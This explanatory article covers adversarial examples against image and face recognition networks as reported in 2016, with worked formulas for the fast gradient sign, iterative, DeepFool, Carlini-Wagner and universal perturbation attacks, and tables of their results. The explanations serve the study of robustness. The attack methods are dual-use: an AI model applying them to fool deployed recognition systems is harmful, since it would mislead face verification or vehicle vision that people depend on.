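# Flaws in neural networks that recognise objects and faces, as reported in 2016

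## How the systems worked and what was reported in 2016

A deep neural network is a computer program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights using labelled examples until the program mostly gives the right labels. Between 2012 and 2015, these networks became the dominant method for recognising objects and faces in photographs, and they exceeded the recorded human scores on one well-known test for each task.

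In 2016 several papers and press articles described how the same networks go wrong. Someone who knows a network's weights can alter a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, but the network mislabels it. Some of these alterations still work after the attacker prints the picture and photographs it with a phone. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, usually while a person still sees what they show. The pattern of changes to the pixels is called the perturbation. Networks also made mistakes without any attack, on pictures that people find easy.

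### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical network of the period, which takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through 19 layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. In the simplest variant, every negative result becomes zero before the next layer. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. After training, the grids in the first layer mostly respond to edges and textures. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object the network is trained to recognise.

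The scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes, where zᵢ is the score for class i. Suppose a toy network that recognises three objects gives a picture of a washing machine the scores 5 for "washer", 3 for "dishwasher" and 1 for "hamster". The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the score for "washer" falls by 1.5 and the score for "dishwasher" rises by 1.5, the probability of "dishwasher" becomes 71.5%. The probabilities add up to 100% over the known classes whatever the picture shows, even if it contains no object at all.

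Training usually measures how wrong the network is with the cross-entropy loss, J(X, y) = −log p(y|X), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y for the image X. For the washing machine, the loss is 0.14 before the change in scores and 1.34 after it. Backpropagation works from the output back towards the input and finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Together, these rates form the gradient. Training leaves the images unchanged and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over the whole collection of images many times.

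Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but the gradient can also be taken with respect to the image. Kaiming He and colleagues note that training doesn't need this second gradient, so the backward calculation can stop just short of the first layer's input, which is the image. To find the gradient an attacker needs, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the image, X. The result is one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker can therefore learn from a single backward pass which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

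### ImageNet and the human score

ImageNet is a collection of 14,197,122 photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts taken from the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest built on the collection, which used 1,000 of these concepts. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images, checked them on 50,000 validation images and submitted answers for 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

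*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper on that year's winning network, GoogLeNet, explains the two measures of accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is how often the correct label is the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy is how often it is among the first five. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error. This more lenient measure makes some sense, since each photograph has only one official label but may contain several objects. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. By 2017 it was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

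To measure human performance, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked the annotator to pick five categories. People without training did badly, mostly because they did not know which labels existed. The human score therefore comes from two annotators who practised first and took about a minute per image on average.

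| Who or what | Images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, after practice on 500 images | 1,500 | 5.1% |
| GoogLeNet on the same sample | 1,500 | 6.8% |
| Second annotator, after practice on 100 images | 258 | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet on the same sample | 258 | 5.8% |
| Best single network of He and colleagues | 50,000 (validation) | 5.71% |
| Six networks of He and colleagues combined | 100,000 (test) | 4.94% |

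The "human-level performance" that networks overtook in 2015 was the score of one well-prepared person, shown in the first line of this table. That score came from a sample of 1,500 images, which leaves a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way. The lead of 0.16 points that He and colleagues reported in February 2015 was therefore too small to settle much, but the next contest winner's error rate of 3.57% was clearly better than the human score. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of the person's errors to fine distinctions, such as those among the dataset's 120 or so kinds of dog, and another 24% to not realising that the right label was on the list. A network trained on a thousand labels and over a million pictures has an obvious advantage in avoiding both kinds of error, but this advantage has little to do with distinguishing very different objects, such as a dog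 and an aeroplane.

He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. They wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases trivial for a person. On 20 February Fortune (2016) described a study, led by Shimon Ullman of the Weizmann Institute of Science, in which 14,000 people looked at tiny or blurred fragments of pictures, such as part of a bicycle's handlebars or the nose of a fly. Even the best computer systems did far worse than the people, and in one test their recognition rates were up to ten times worse.

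### Recognising a face

A face recognition system first detects a face in the picture and cuts it out. It then aligns the face, shifting and warping it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. Next, it converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, using a method trained to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. *Large Scale Strongly Supervised Ensemble Metric Learning* (2012) describes one such method, which uses the ordinary geometric distance between two lists to measure how alike the faces are. *DeepFace* (2014) used a deep network for the conversion. The network had more than 120 million parameters and was trained on four million pictures of over 4,000 people.

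The next step depends on the task. The scikit-learn documentation page *The Labeled Faces in the Wild face recognition dataset* defines the two main ones. In verification, the system decides whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does when it compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face. In identification, it looks for the name of an unknown face in a gallery of known people. Both tasks in practice need an acceptance threshold, the minimum score at which the system accepts a match. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more rightful users, so whoever runs the system has to choose where to set it. A system with a short, fixed list of people can instead treat each person as a class and use softmax at the end, as an object classifier does, without using distances.

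Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is the test behind the claim that computers recognise faces better than people. It holds 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, taken from the web. *A simple and effective postprocessing method for image classification* (2019) describes the standard test as 6,000 pairs of pictures. The system must say whether each pair shows the same person, and half of them do, so guessing would score 50%. DeepFace reached 97.35%. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) then reported 98.52%, compared with 97.53% for people who saw the faces cropped.

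On 6,000 pairs, the people would have made about 148 mistakes and GaussianFace about 89. "Better than humans" therefore meant about 60 fewer mistakes at matching pairs of cropped web photographs of people, many of them famous. The result did not show that GaussianFace was better at picking a face out of a crowd. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the dataset's home page, warns that results on pairs are a very poor guide to one-to-many recognition, and that many groups of people are poorly represented in the pictures.

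A rough calculation illustrates the warning about crowds. If GaussianFace had the same error rate on matching and non-matching pairs, it accepted about 1.5% of the pairs that showed two different people. At that rate, a search through a gallery of 1,000 strangers would return about 15 wrong names. An operator would raise the threshold to avoid this but would then miss more true matches, which the headline accuracy doesn't reflect. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, who include curators of the dataset, also put accuracy on parts of the benchmark close to 100%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

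### What an attacker knows, and the work before 2016

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights, and can compute the gradient at the image directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attacks are possible largely because adversarial examples made for one model tend to mislead others, which is called transfer. The attacker builds their own model, makes an adversarial example for it, and tries that example on the target.

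Attacks also differ in how the altered input reaches the model. Most early work assumed that the attacker could give the model a digital file directly, with every pixel exactly as computed. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object or a person's appearance and a camera records it, so lighting, angle and the camera all affect the recorded image. The main experiments by Kurakin and colleagues were both white-box and physical. In a small black-box demonstration, they also showed printed images to a phone app that ran a different model.

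Adversarial manipulation of classifiers is older than deep networks. Kurakin and colleagues trace it back to 2004, and cite Biggio and colleagues' *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013) for attacks on models already trained, with spam filters and malware detectors as the natural targets. Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that deep image networks were vulnerable too. They found that small computed changes to an image cause errors far more often than random noise does, even when the noise is much stronger. They also found that changes computed to fool one network often fool others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced a method of computing such changes that needs only one gradient calculation per image.

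By the spring of 2016, this work had reached the general press. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* described it using pictures that became standard examples, including a school bus that a network labelled an ostrich and a panda that it labelled a gibbon. According to the article, the Google group waited two years before publishing its first paper to make sure the effect was not an anomaly. The article also covered a new black-box attack by researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and the US Army Research Laboratory, which succeeded up to 84.24% of the time against a network hosted on an online service. The researchers had trained that network themselves, but their attack did not rely on this.

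Popular Science also quoted a sceptic, Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University. She argued that an attacker who can feed any image to a driverless car's vision system doesn't need a subtle one and can simply show it a stop sign. She also doubted that the low-resolution cameras in such cars would pick up a perturbation painted on a real sign. Her first point is sound and limits what purely digital attacks prove about cars, and her second could be tested by experiment.

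### The reports from July onwards

In July 2016 MIT Technology Review published *Machine Vision’s Achilles’ Heel Revealed by Google Brain Researchers*, about a paper released that month by Kurakin and colleagues. The article opened with the premise that machine vision "is now superhuman", citing a top-5 error of 3.46% for Google's Inception v3 network, compared with about 5% for people. It then reported the paper's finding that many adversarial images still got wrong labels after the researchers had printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone.

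The article summarises the paper fairly but is imprecise about details. It credited the team with the first systematic study of adversarial images and said that nobody understood how best to make them, although the simplest of the paper's three methods came from 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues. It said that the team printed all their adversarial images, 50,000 for each method, but according to the paper's later text, each printed experiment used 102. It also said that the strongest method cut accuracy to zero on all 50,000 images, but according to the paper, the method prevents most of them from being classified correctly.

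The article also quoted the paper's suggestion that subtle markings on a person's face might make a system mistake them for somebody else. This was conjecture, as the paper contains no experiment on faces. Wired's *How To Fool AI Into Seeing Something That Isn’t There*, also from July, quoted Goodfellow on the limits of the work: "We don't know for sure we could do that in the real world." He said the group had shown that it could fool a camera.

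Vice interviewed Kurakin and reported that the software misclassified the noisiest photographs as often as 97% of the time. The highest rate in the paper's later tables is 94.9%, for images the researchers selected because the attack already worked on the digital file. For images picked at random, the highest rate was about 64%. Vice also wrote that Google's software struggled with "grainy, less-than-perfect pictures", but ordinary grain causes far fewer errors. Although the perturbation looks like grain to a person, the attacker computes it from the network's gradient.

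On 29 September a blog post, *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (2016), explained that the July result surprised people who followed the subject because one would expect the noise of the physical world to ruin such a finely tuned pattern. In an October paper, Sharif and colleagues presented printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, which gave the conjecture about faces its first real test within three months. In another paper that month, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported universal perturbations, single fixed patterns that change a network's answer on most images.

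These failures are of different kinds, though the press tended to describe them all as machines being fooled. In the phone, eyeglass and universal-perturbation papers, an attacker starts from a real object or face and computes a change that will fool a model. The change may work on one image or thousands, and it may reach the model as a file or through a camera. Fooling images do not start from a real object. They mean nothing to a person, but a network still labels them with high confidence. Popular Science described networks that found objects in white noise, most often a horse in Goodfellow's trials. No attacker is involved when a system fails on the image fragments in Fortune's February report, or when a face recognition system confuses strangers in a large gallery, so a defence that blocks computed perturbations may not help with these errors.

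## How a small change to an image is computed

An attacker can use the gradient at an image to compute an adversarial example in two ways. One is to require a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. The other is to limit the size of the change and look for the one that raises the loss most. Results from the two approaches are hard to compare because the first gives a distance and the second an error rate.

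*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the size of a change. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the change to every value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and the limit called epsilon (ε) applies to this measure. The measures can differ widely for the same change. Turning one black pixel white gives a tiny L0 but the largest possible L∞, while changing every value by 1 does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three perfectly measures what people see.

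An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others rescale them to between 0 and 1. A change of 1 on the first scale is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the second.

### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the wrong label. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network answer l:

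minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation and f is the network's label. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is the difficult part. As the image changes, the label stays the same for a while and then jumps, so it has no slope for a search to follow. Szegedy's group therefore replaced the condition with a penalty that changes smoothly:

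minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is small when the network gives label l a high probability. The constant c sets the penalty for distortion. If c is too high, the search stays too close to the original image to reach the wrong label, and if it is too low, the search distorts the image more than necessary. The method therefore solves the problem for many values of c and keeps the image closest to the original that gets label l. It finds each solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation procedure that computes many gradients and uses the changes between them to choose its next step.

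If the loss were bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, this procedure would find the closest image with the wrong label. A neural network's loss has a far more complicated shape, so the procedure finds a close image with the wrong label, but a closer one may exist.

Szegedy and colleagues made small changes to a series of unrelated pictures so that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255, and they chose the pictures they printed at random. They also tested a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Computed changes with an average size of 0.065 made it misread every digit in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%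 of the digits.

The search was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later timed it on a laptop. For one network it took more than 50 seconds per image, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. That is fast enough for a demonstration but too slow for a test on tens of thousands of photographs.

### Many tiny pushes in the same direction

An example with invented weights shows why a method that needs much less computation can work. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the inputs run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each input by one level, 1/255, can raise the score by increasing every input that has a positive weight and decreasing every input that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.001 × 1/255, or about four millionths,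 to the score, so together they add 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each move. The moves are as large as before, but about half of them lower the score and cancel most of the others. The average total is zero. The typical size of the total, measured by the standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so the standard deviation is 388 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.0015.

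The attacker's pattern is therefore 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. To match a one-level change in the attacker's pattern, random noise would have to move every input by 388 levels, but a pixel value has a range of only 255. In the washing-machine example, the score for "washer" was 2 higher than the score for "dishwasher". If the invented sum stood for the difference between those scores, moving every input by four levels in the worst direction would shift it by 2.36, enough to put "dishwasher" ahead. Four levels of random noise would typically shift it by 0.006.

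*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker who can change each of n inputs by at most ε can shift their weighted sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The combined effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A deep network isn't a weighted sum. Close to any particular image, however, it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this approximation to build the fast gradient sign method, or fast method for short:

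X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y))

Here ∇_X J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, +1 or −1. Suppose two pixels have values of 120 and 45, and the loss rises by 0.02 per unit increase in the first and falls by 0.0001 per unit increase in the second. With an epsilon of 8, the new values are 128 and 37. The loss is 200 times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but both change by the full 8. Because the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker gains nothing by changing one by less than 8.

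The calculation takes one backward pass. For a model that is actually based on a weighted sum, it gives the most damaging change the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An epsilon of 0.25, on the scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost pure black and white. Far smaller changes worked on photographs. GoogLeNet labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after a change with an epsilon of 0.007, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

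### Smaller steps and a chosen label

The gradient describes the loss only at the image where the attacker computed it. After a long jump it may be out of date, and some pixels may by then have moved the wrong way. In their paper on printed images, Kurakin and colleagues dealt with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method:

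X₀ = X, and X_(N+1) = Clip{ X_N + α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y)) }

The step size α was 1, so each step moved every pixel value by one level. After each step, clipping keeps every value within epsilon of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. With an epsilon of 8, a pixel that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. A pixel may rise for six steps and fall for four, ending two levels from where it began. The resulting perturbation is finer than that of the fast method, which moves nearly every pixel by the full epsilon.

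Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps when ε is 4 and 20 when ε is 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to allow enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its range, plus a few more, without the experiments needing too much computation.

Neither the fast method nor the basic iterative method specifies which wrong label the network should give. With 1,000 labels, many of them for breeds of dog, the result is often a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. For more serious mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative least-likely-class method. It first runs the network on the clean image and picks the label with the lowest probability, y_LL. For a picture of a dog this might be "aeroplane". It then steps towards that label:

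X₀ = X, and X_(N+1) = Clip{ X_N − α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_LL)) }

The formula has a minus sign because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen wrong label rather than raise the loss for the right one. The step size, the number of steps and the clipping are unchanged.

### The test on 50,000 images

Kurakin and colleagues tested the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 network and values of epsilon from 2 to 128. They fed the altered images to the network as files, without printing or photographing them. Even at an epsilon of 2, less than 1% of the pixel range, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%.

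With the fast method, accuracy stayed at about the same level until epsilon reached 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128. The researchers attribute the final decline to the amount of noise, which by then made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. Failing on such pictures doesn't show any special weakness in a network. On a weighted sum, an attack with an epsilon of 32 would be 16 times as strong as one with an epsilon of 2. Since accuracy barely changed over that range, the straight-line approximation behind the fast method evidently stops being accurate for changes of that size.

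The basic iterative method caused more misclassifications than the fast method up to an epsilon of about 48 and then stopped improving. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small values of epsilon. The team published exact figures later that year in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), where the fast method reduced top-1 accuracy to between 31% and 37% for epsilons from 2 to 32. They also tested iterative attacks, and a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, on Inception v3 networks with ordinary training. Each cell below gives top-1 accuracy, then top-5 accuracy.

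| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% / 94.0% | 30.8% / 60.0% | 27.2% / 55.6% | 27.2% / 55.1% | 29.5% / 57.2% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% / 94.1% | 31.4% / 43.1% | 28.1% / 34.8% | 26.4% / 30.2% | 25.9% / 28.8% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% / 94.1% | 23.3% / 49.3% | 5.5% / 18.8% | 1.8% / 7.8% | 0.7% / 4.4% |

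Top-1 accuracy stays at 27% or more when an attacker aims at an unlikely label in one step, and at about 26% or more when the attacker takes many steps without a target. Taking many steps towards an unlikely label can reduce it to 0.7%, or about 350 correct answers out of 50,000. At an epsilon of 2, this combined attack still left nearly a quarter of the images correctly labelled.

These figures count an attack as successful whenever the network's answer differs from the official label, so they don't show how often it made a mistake as large as calling a dog an aeroplane. None of the methods is guaranteed to work on a particular image. Even on clean images, the network's first choice was wrong more than a fifth of the time.

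For the rest of their experiments, including those with the camera, Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon at or below 16, which is about 6% of the pixel range. They chose this limit because they judged, from looking at the pictures themselves, that people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all. They report no test with human viewers. Attacks within the limit still caused many errors.

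### Steps to the nearest boundary

A fixed epsilon allows the same amount of change to every image, but some images need much less than others before their label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a faster way to find the smallest change needed for each image. Their method, DeepFool, uses the geometry of decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of images for which two labels have equal scores, so an image's label changes when it crosses one.

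For a model with two labels and a weighted-sum score f(x) = w·x + b, the label depends on whether f(x) is positive or negative, and the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest way from a point to a flat surface is a straight line at right angles to it, which gives an exact formula:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The L2 distance from an image to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. In the example with 150,528 invented weights, ‖w‖ is about 0.388, so an image with a score of 0.59 is about 1.52 from the boundary. The shortest path moves every input by 1/255, just as the fast method would. The two methods agree only because all the invented weights are the same size. If the sizes differed, DeepFool would move each input in proportion to its weight, while the fast method would still move them all by the same amount.

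A deep network has many labels, and the boundaries between them are curved. DeepFool computes the gradient of each label's score at the current image and treats the boundaries as flat. It estimates the distance to the boundary between the current label and each other label by dividing the gap between their scores by the size of the difference between their gradients. It then steps to the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes.

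DeepFool has no set target and moves the image towards whichever wrong label has the nearest estimated boundary, which may not be the label with the second-highest score. In the washing-machine example, the score for "washer" is 2 higher than for "dishwasher" and 4 higher than for "hamster". If the gradient differences had sizes of 0.5 and 2, the estimated distances would be 4 for "dishwasher" and 2 for "hamster", so DeepFool would move the image towards "hamster".

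These steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. Like the search by Szegedy's group, it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation, but it found slightly smaller ones than that search and was much faster. On one network, the older search took over 50 seconds, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the fast method took 0.18 seconds.

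On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had an L2 norm about 0.2% of the image's. The figure for the fast method was 4.7%, about 25 times as much. This comparison puts the fast method at a disadvantage because it was designed for a limit on L∞. The researchers also used a single epsilon for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, so most images received more distortion than necessary. When they repeated the comparison using L∞, on smaller networks and datasets, the fast method needed only about two to three times as much distortion as DeepFool.

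### An objective built on the gap between scores

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a set of attacks that they had built to test a proposed defence, defensive distillation, which the attacks defeated. They returned to the penalty approach of Szegedy's group, but replaced almost every part of it. For a target label t, their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

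Z(x′)_i is the network's raw score for label i, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The inner part of f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. If the target is "hamster" and the scores for "washer", "dishwasher" and "hamster" are 5, 3 and 1, f is 5 − 1 = 4. As the search changes the image, f falls, and it reaches zero when the score for "hamster" equals the highest other score. The constant κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the others before f stops falling. At κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main tests, raising the target's score further doesn't lower f once the target leads, so the search can focus on reducing the distortion. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change to the image.

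They chose this formula after testing seven versions of f on MNIST, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. The version that used raw scores always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded, but its average distance was 4.35. Three versions based on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

They attribute this to softmax, which flattens the slope when the network is confident. For one of the weaker functions, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and about half a million times larger, 2⁻¹, at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the slope steepens, and the search moves rapidly towards the target label without limiting distortion. Raw scores change more steadily, so a single value of c can work throughout.

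The attack also has to keep the image valid. Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping values to that range can leave the search stuck at its edge. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and let the search adjust w freely. Image files store only whole-number levels, so they then rounded the result. Rounding can undo an attack that changes pixels by a fraction of a level, though it hardly affects one that changes them by 10% of the range. If rounding spoiled the attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

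They chose c with 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest value that worked, with up to 10,000 steps in each round. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

On 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. A distance of 0.32 is equivalent to changing about 6,700 of these values, or 2.5%, by one level each. The L0 version of the attack, which repeatedly drops the least important pixels from the set it can change, changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels. It needed to change 5,200 to produce the least likely label.

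For L∞, they compared their attack with the fast and iterative methods. The table gives the average size of the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
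| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

When any wrong label counts as success, the fast method, which takes the least computation, does as well as the most elaborate one. It does better here than in the 50,000-image test, at least partly because Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest epsilon that worked on each image, while Kurakin's team applied one epsilon to all. When the attacker wants a specific wrong label, a single step almost never works, and the more careful search produces about half the distortion of the iterative method, or less.

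Carlini and Wagner also claim that they could give an image any label they liked by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, or one level. Their average change was 0.004, or one level, when any wrong label would do, which supports the claim in that case. But the average was about one and a half levels for a random target and two and a half for the least likely label, so one level can't have been enough for every image and every label. Changes of two or three levels are still far below the limit of 16 that Kurakin's team had considered hard to notice.

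### What researchers use now

These methods are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists the fast method, the basic iterative method and the attack by Carlini and Wagner among the main gradient-based attacks on classifiers. It also lists projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) treats as the standard choice in practice. PGD is similar to the basic iterative method. The difference, according to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), is that PGD starts from a random point within the allowed range instead of from the original image.

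Researchers no longer rely on one attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist perturbations, uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks at a single epsilon. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues argue that a single epsilon is a poor basis for a ranking, because one model may resist small changes better and another large ones. When they varied epsilon under L∞, all ten ImageNet models they compared moved by at least two places in the ranking. They prefer attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, as DeepFool does, because the results show how accuracy falls at every size of change. They combine several such attacks and allow 4,000 to 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network, whereas the fast method needs one of each.

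Even a budget of that size isn't enough to determine how robust a network is. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that would work. If an attack fails, a better search might still succeed, so, as Scionis and colleagues point out, a model that scores well may have a strong defence or may only have faced a weak attack.

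## One change that works on many images and many networks

The methods described so far use the weights of the network under attack to compute a new perturbation for each image. In 2016 researchers found that attacks can often work without a separate computation for each image, or without those weights.

### A single pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a fixed perturbation v that meets two conditions:

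‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the network's label for an image x, and P is a probability over natural images. The first condition limits the size of the pattern, measured by the L2 or L∞ norm, to ξ. The second requires the pattern to change the label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, which is 80% if δ is 0.2.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes. It counts any change from the network's original label, even one that corrects a mistake. Since these networks label most unaltered photographs correctly, most of the changes are new mistakes.

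The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a sample of images one at a time. It adds the current pattern to each image and checks whether the network's label changes. If the label stays the same, the search uses DeepFool, which steps to the nearest decision boundary, to find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, and adds that change to the pattern. It then moves to the next image.

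The pattern may now be too large, so the search replaces it with the nearest one within the limit. It clips each value for an L∞ limit, as in the basic iterative method, and scales down the whole pattern for an L2 limit. A push that helps with one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the search makes several passes through the sample until the fooling rate is high enough.

The procedure does not search for the smallest pattern that would work, and it can produce more than one. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group got a different pattern each time they shuffled the sample. They compared five such patterns for GoogLeNet using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns at right angles, and no pair scored above 0.1.

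They computed each pattern from 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images, which the search had not used. The limit was 10 levels for L∞ and 2,000 for L2, each about 4% of the corresponding figure for an average image. The last column of the table shows the results for the five other networks on images with the 10-level pattern added.

| Pattern computed on | Fooling rate, L∞ limit of 10 | Fooling rate, L2 limit of 2,000 | Range on the five other networks, L∞ limit of 10 |
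|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

Even the least affected network changed its answer on more than three quarters of the images. A random pattern with an L2 size of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's answers, so the size of the pattern doesn't explain the result. The order of the networks depends on which limit is used. VGG-16 is among the least affected under the L∞ limit and the most affected under the L2 limit, so the table is poor evidence that any of the six designs is safer.

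The patterns fooled the networks at almost the same rate on new images as on the images used to find them. A much smaller sample of 500 images, which can cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still produced a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. A pattern that works on classes missing from its sample must exploit something many classes have in common, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced to similarities in the decision boundaries around different images.

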